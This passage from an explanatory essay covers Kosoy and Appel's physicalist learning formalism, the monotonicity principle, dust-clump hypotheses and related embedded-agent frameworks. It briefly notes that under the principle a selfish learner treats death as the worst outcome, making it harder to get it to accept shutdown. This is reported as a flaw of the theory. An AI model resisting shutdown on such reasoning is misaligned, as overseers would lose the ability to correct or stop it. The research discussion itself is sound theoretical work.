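The 2021 results also assume finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed number of time steps. With infinitely many states, the transform can change abruptly, so an arbitrarily small physical difference can determine whether a program counts as running. Suppose a grain moves by 1/*n* millimetres if the output is 1 and stays still if it is 0. With exact positions, *d* is 1 for every *n*, but in the limit the grain doesn't move and *d* drops to 0.

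Kosoy and Appel expect their learner to learn faster because its hypotheses are shorter, but the post proves no improved bound. In the interview, Kosoy sketched a simple bound. If some experiment has almost no downside and reveals which universe the learner is in, the learner should do about as well as if it had known from the start. But a Cartesian learner might do equally well with such an experiment. To support the complaint about Occam's razor, someone would have to show that the physicalist learner needs less data on the same problem.

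### Why running more programs is never worse

The learner could ignore dust because of the monotonicity principle, a rule about the loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is. Kosoy and Appel define loss by which programs the world runs and what those programs output, because hypotheses can describe physics in different terms. The principle requires that running more programs never increases the loss.

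Kosoy illustrates it with a learner that cares only about two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The world may run the learner's program on both inputs, on one or on neither.

| Inputs on which the world runs the program | What the principle requires |
|---|---|
| Neither | No other case is worse |
| Red only | No worse than neither, no better than both |
| Green only | No worse than neither, no better than both |
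| Both | No other case is better |

The learner can prefer either red or green rooms, but it can't prefer not existing to seeing a red room, even if it finds red rooms unbearable.

The principle follows from the one-sidedness of the transform, which never rules out that something is already running a given program. Suppose a program simulates a person in misery, and we set the loss at 1 if the world runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The learner can build a computer that runs the program or leave the world alone. Both choices have a worst-case loss of 1, because the program might already be running even if the learner does nothing. The learner therefore has no reason to avoid building the computer. If we reverse the losses, so that running the program is good, the worst-case loss is 0 for building the computer and 1 for leaving the world alone, so the learner builds it.

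This has the strange consequence that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world, however miserable, never makes things worse. For a selfish learner, the worst outcome is death, which makes it harder to get the learner to accept being shut down. If it has several copies, the best-off one determines its loss, so an extra copy can't increase that loss.

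Most people can imagine lives and worlds that they would consider worse than nothing. Reviewing the post about a year after its publication, Kosoy called this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the formalism. She wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The post itself suggests four responses:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never needed us to be, and we may need a separate theory for creatures like us.
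- The formalism is wrong somewhere. A cheap repair would keep only the cases in which as few programs as possible run, but the transform would then no longer behave consistently when the learner adopts a finer description of the world.
- No learner can be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife, so death doesn't count as the absolute worst case.
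- We should accept the consequences.

The third response explains away a preference that many people hold even though they are confident that death is the end. The second is more promising, but it also changes how the learner must treat the dust. A learner that could wish not to be running would have to worry, in the worst case, about every clump that might be running it. The monotonicity principle lets the present learner disregard those clumps, so a replacement for the principle would need another way to deal with them.

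Kosoy and Appel think the practical damage could be limited if an AI adopted a human user's values in this form. The AI would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future worse than that, but they argue that it would face this choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, but they see little incentive for this unless it serves several users and builds each one a private world that the others would find horrifying.

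### Work since 2021

In the same review, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on its open questions, having mostly worked on the learning theory of infra-Bayesian bandits. She had also devised PreDCA, an AI alignment proposal that depends on the physicalist formalism. According to later notes in the post's list of open problems, there seem to be ways to avoid the monotonicity principle, and there is a solution for quantum physics, which the original version didn't cover.

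Kosoy had outlined an approach to quantum physics on AXRP, calling it fascinating but very preliminary. Quantum mechanics gives a probability distribution for each measurable quantity, but in general no joint distribution for all of them. In her version, every quantity has a definite value, and the learner is completely uncertain about how the values are correlated. The worst case is again when the world runs the fewest programs. She believed she could prove that this gives the usual predictions with only one universe, though she had written out the details only for simple special cases.

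### Other learners inside their worlds

Kosoy and Appel weren't the first to put a learner inside its environment. In the framework of Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the environment computes the agent and can rewrite it at any moment. Let π_*t* be the agent's complete state at step *t*, including its program and memory. The value of a history of such states is

*V*(π_<*t*) = Σ ρ(π_*t* | π_<*t*) [γ_*t* *u*(π_1:*t*) + *V*(π_1:*t*)],

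where the sum runs over all possible next states, ρ is the probability that the environment produces each one, *u* is utility and γ_*t* is the weight given to step *t*. The formula has no separate actions or observations. The only choice is the initial state π_1, which the programmers select from all programs up to some maximum length.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, the "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square has to produce something that avoids them.

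This framework needs no bridge rule, because the programmers already know which cells are the agent. Orseau and Ring do ask "Who is the agent?" and where its boundary lies, but as questions the framework allows us to discuss. It also allows us to ask which environments would probably have produced a given agent, which Kosoy and Appel think a Cartesian learner can't ask.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework includes no method for computing ρ, because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found another difficulty, described in *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can reason its way into postponing an important task forever. Kosoy said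 on AXRP that Orseau and Ring's solution had problems and "did not really take off".

A more recent embedded model also takes the agent's location as given. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton inside the environment's state space and specifies one region each for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

If we replace ρ with the universal prior, the problem of dust clumps returns. Leuenberger makes this replacement by combining Orseau and Ring's formula with Hutter's method for locating an observer. He acknowledges that even after we account for the agent's present state of mind, we must expect representations of "all other physical objects" as well as brains. He sets most of them aside because they probably feel nothing and an agent can hardly influence them. These are reasons to ignore dust when making decisions, as Kosoy and Appel's learner does, but they don't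 make dust less probable.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take a different approach and have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. They call each hypothesis a universe, but the word is misleading here because each one is a probability distribution over histories of actions and observations. A hypothesis that begins with the laws of physics would still need a bridge rule to convert physical states into those histories, and that rule would now have to account for actions as well.

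This work focuses mainly on agents that resemble each other. When two agents in a universe share code, the universe has a shorter description than its parts described separately, so a simplicity prior gives it more weight. Suppose an agent's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, and its environment, which contains another robot with the same policy, takes 50,000. Together they take little more than 50,000, because the policy has to be described only once. Each agent therefore has reason to expect the other to act as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical AI systems, this can make cooperation the better choice.

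Predicting its own actions should help a learner reject the dust hypothesis, though Meulemans and colleagues don't apply their theory to dust. In the robot hypothesis, the simulated chip already computes the learner's actions, and the bridge rule only has to read them off. A clump of dust doesn't compute them, so a typical dust rule does no better than chance. If the learner chooses between two actions at each step, and the robot hypothesis predicts the choice with certainty, each step adds one bit of evidence against the dust hypothesis. The two hypotheses could still start with equal weight.
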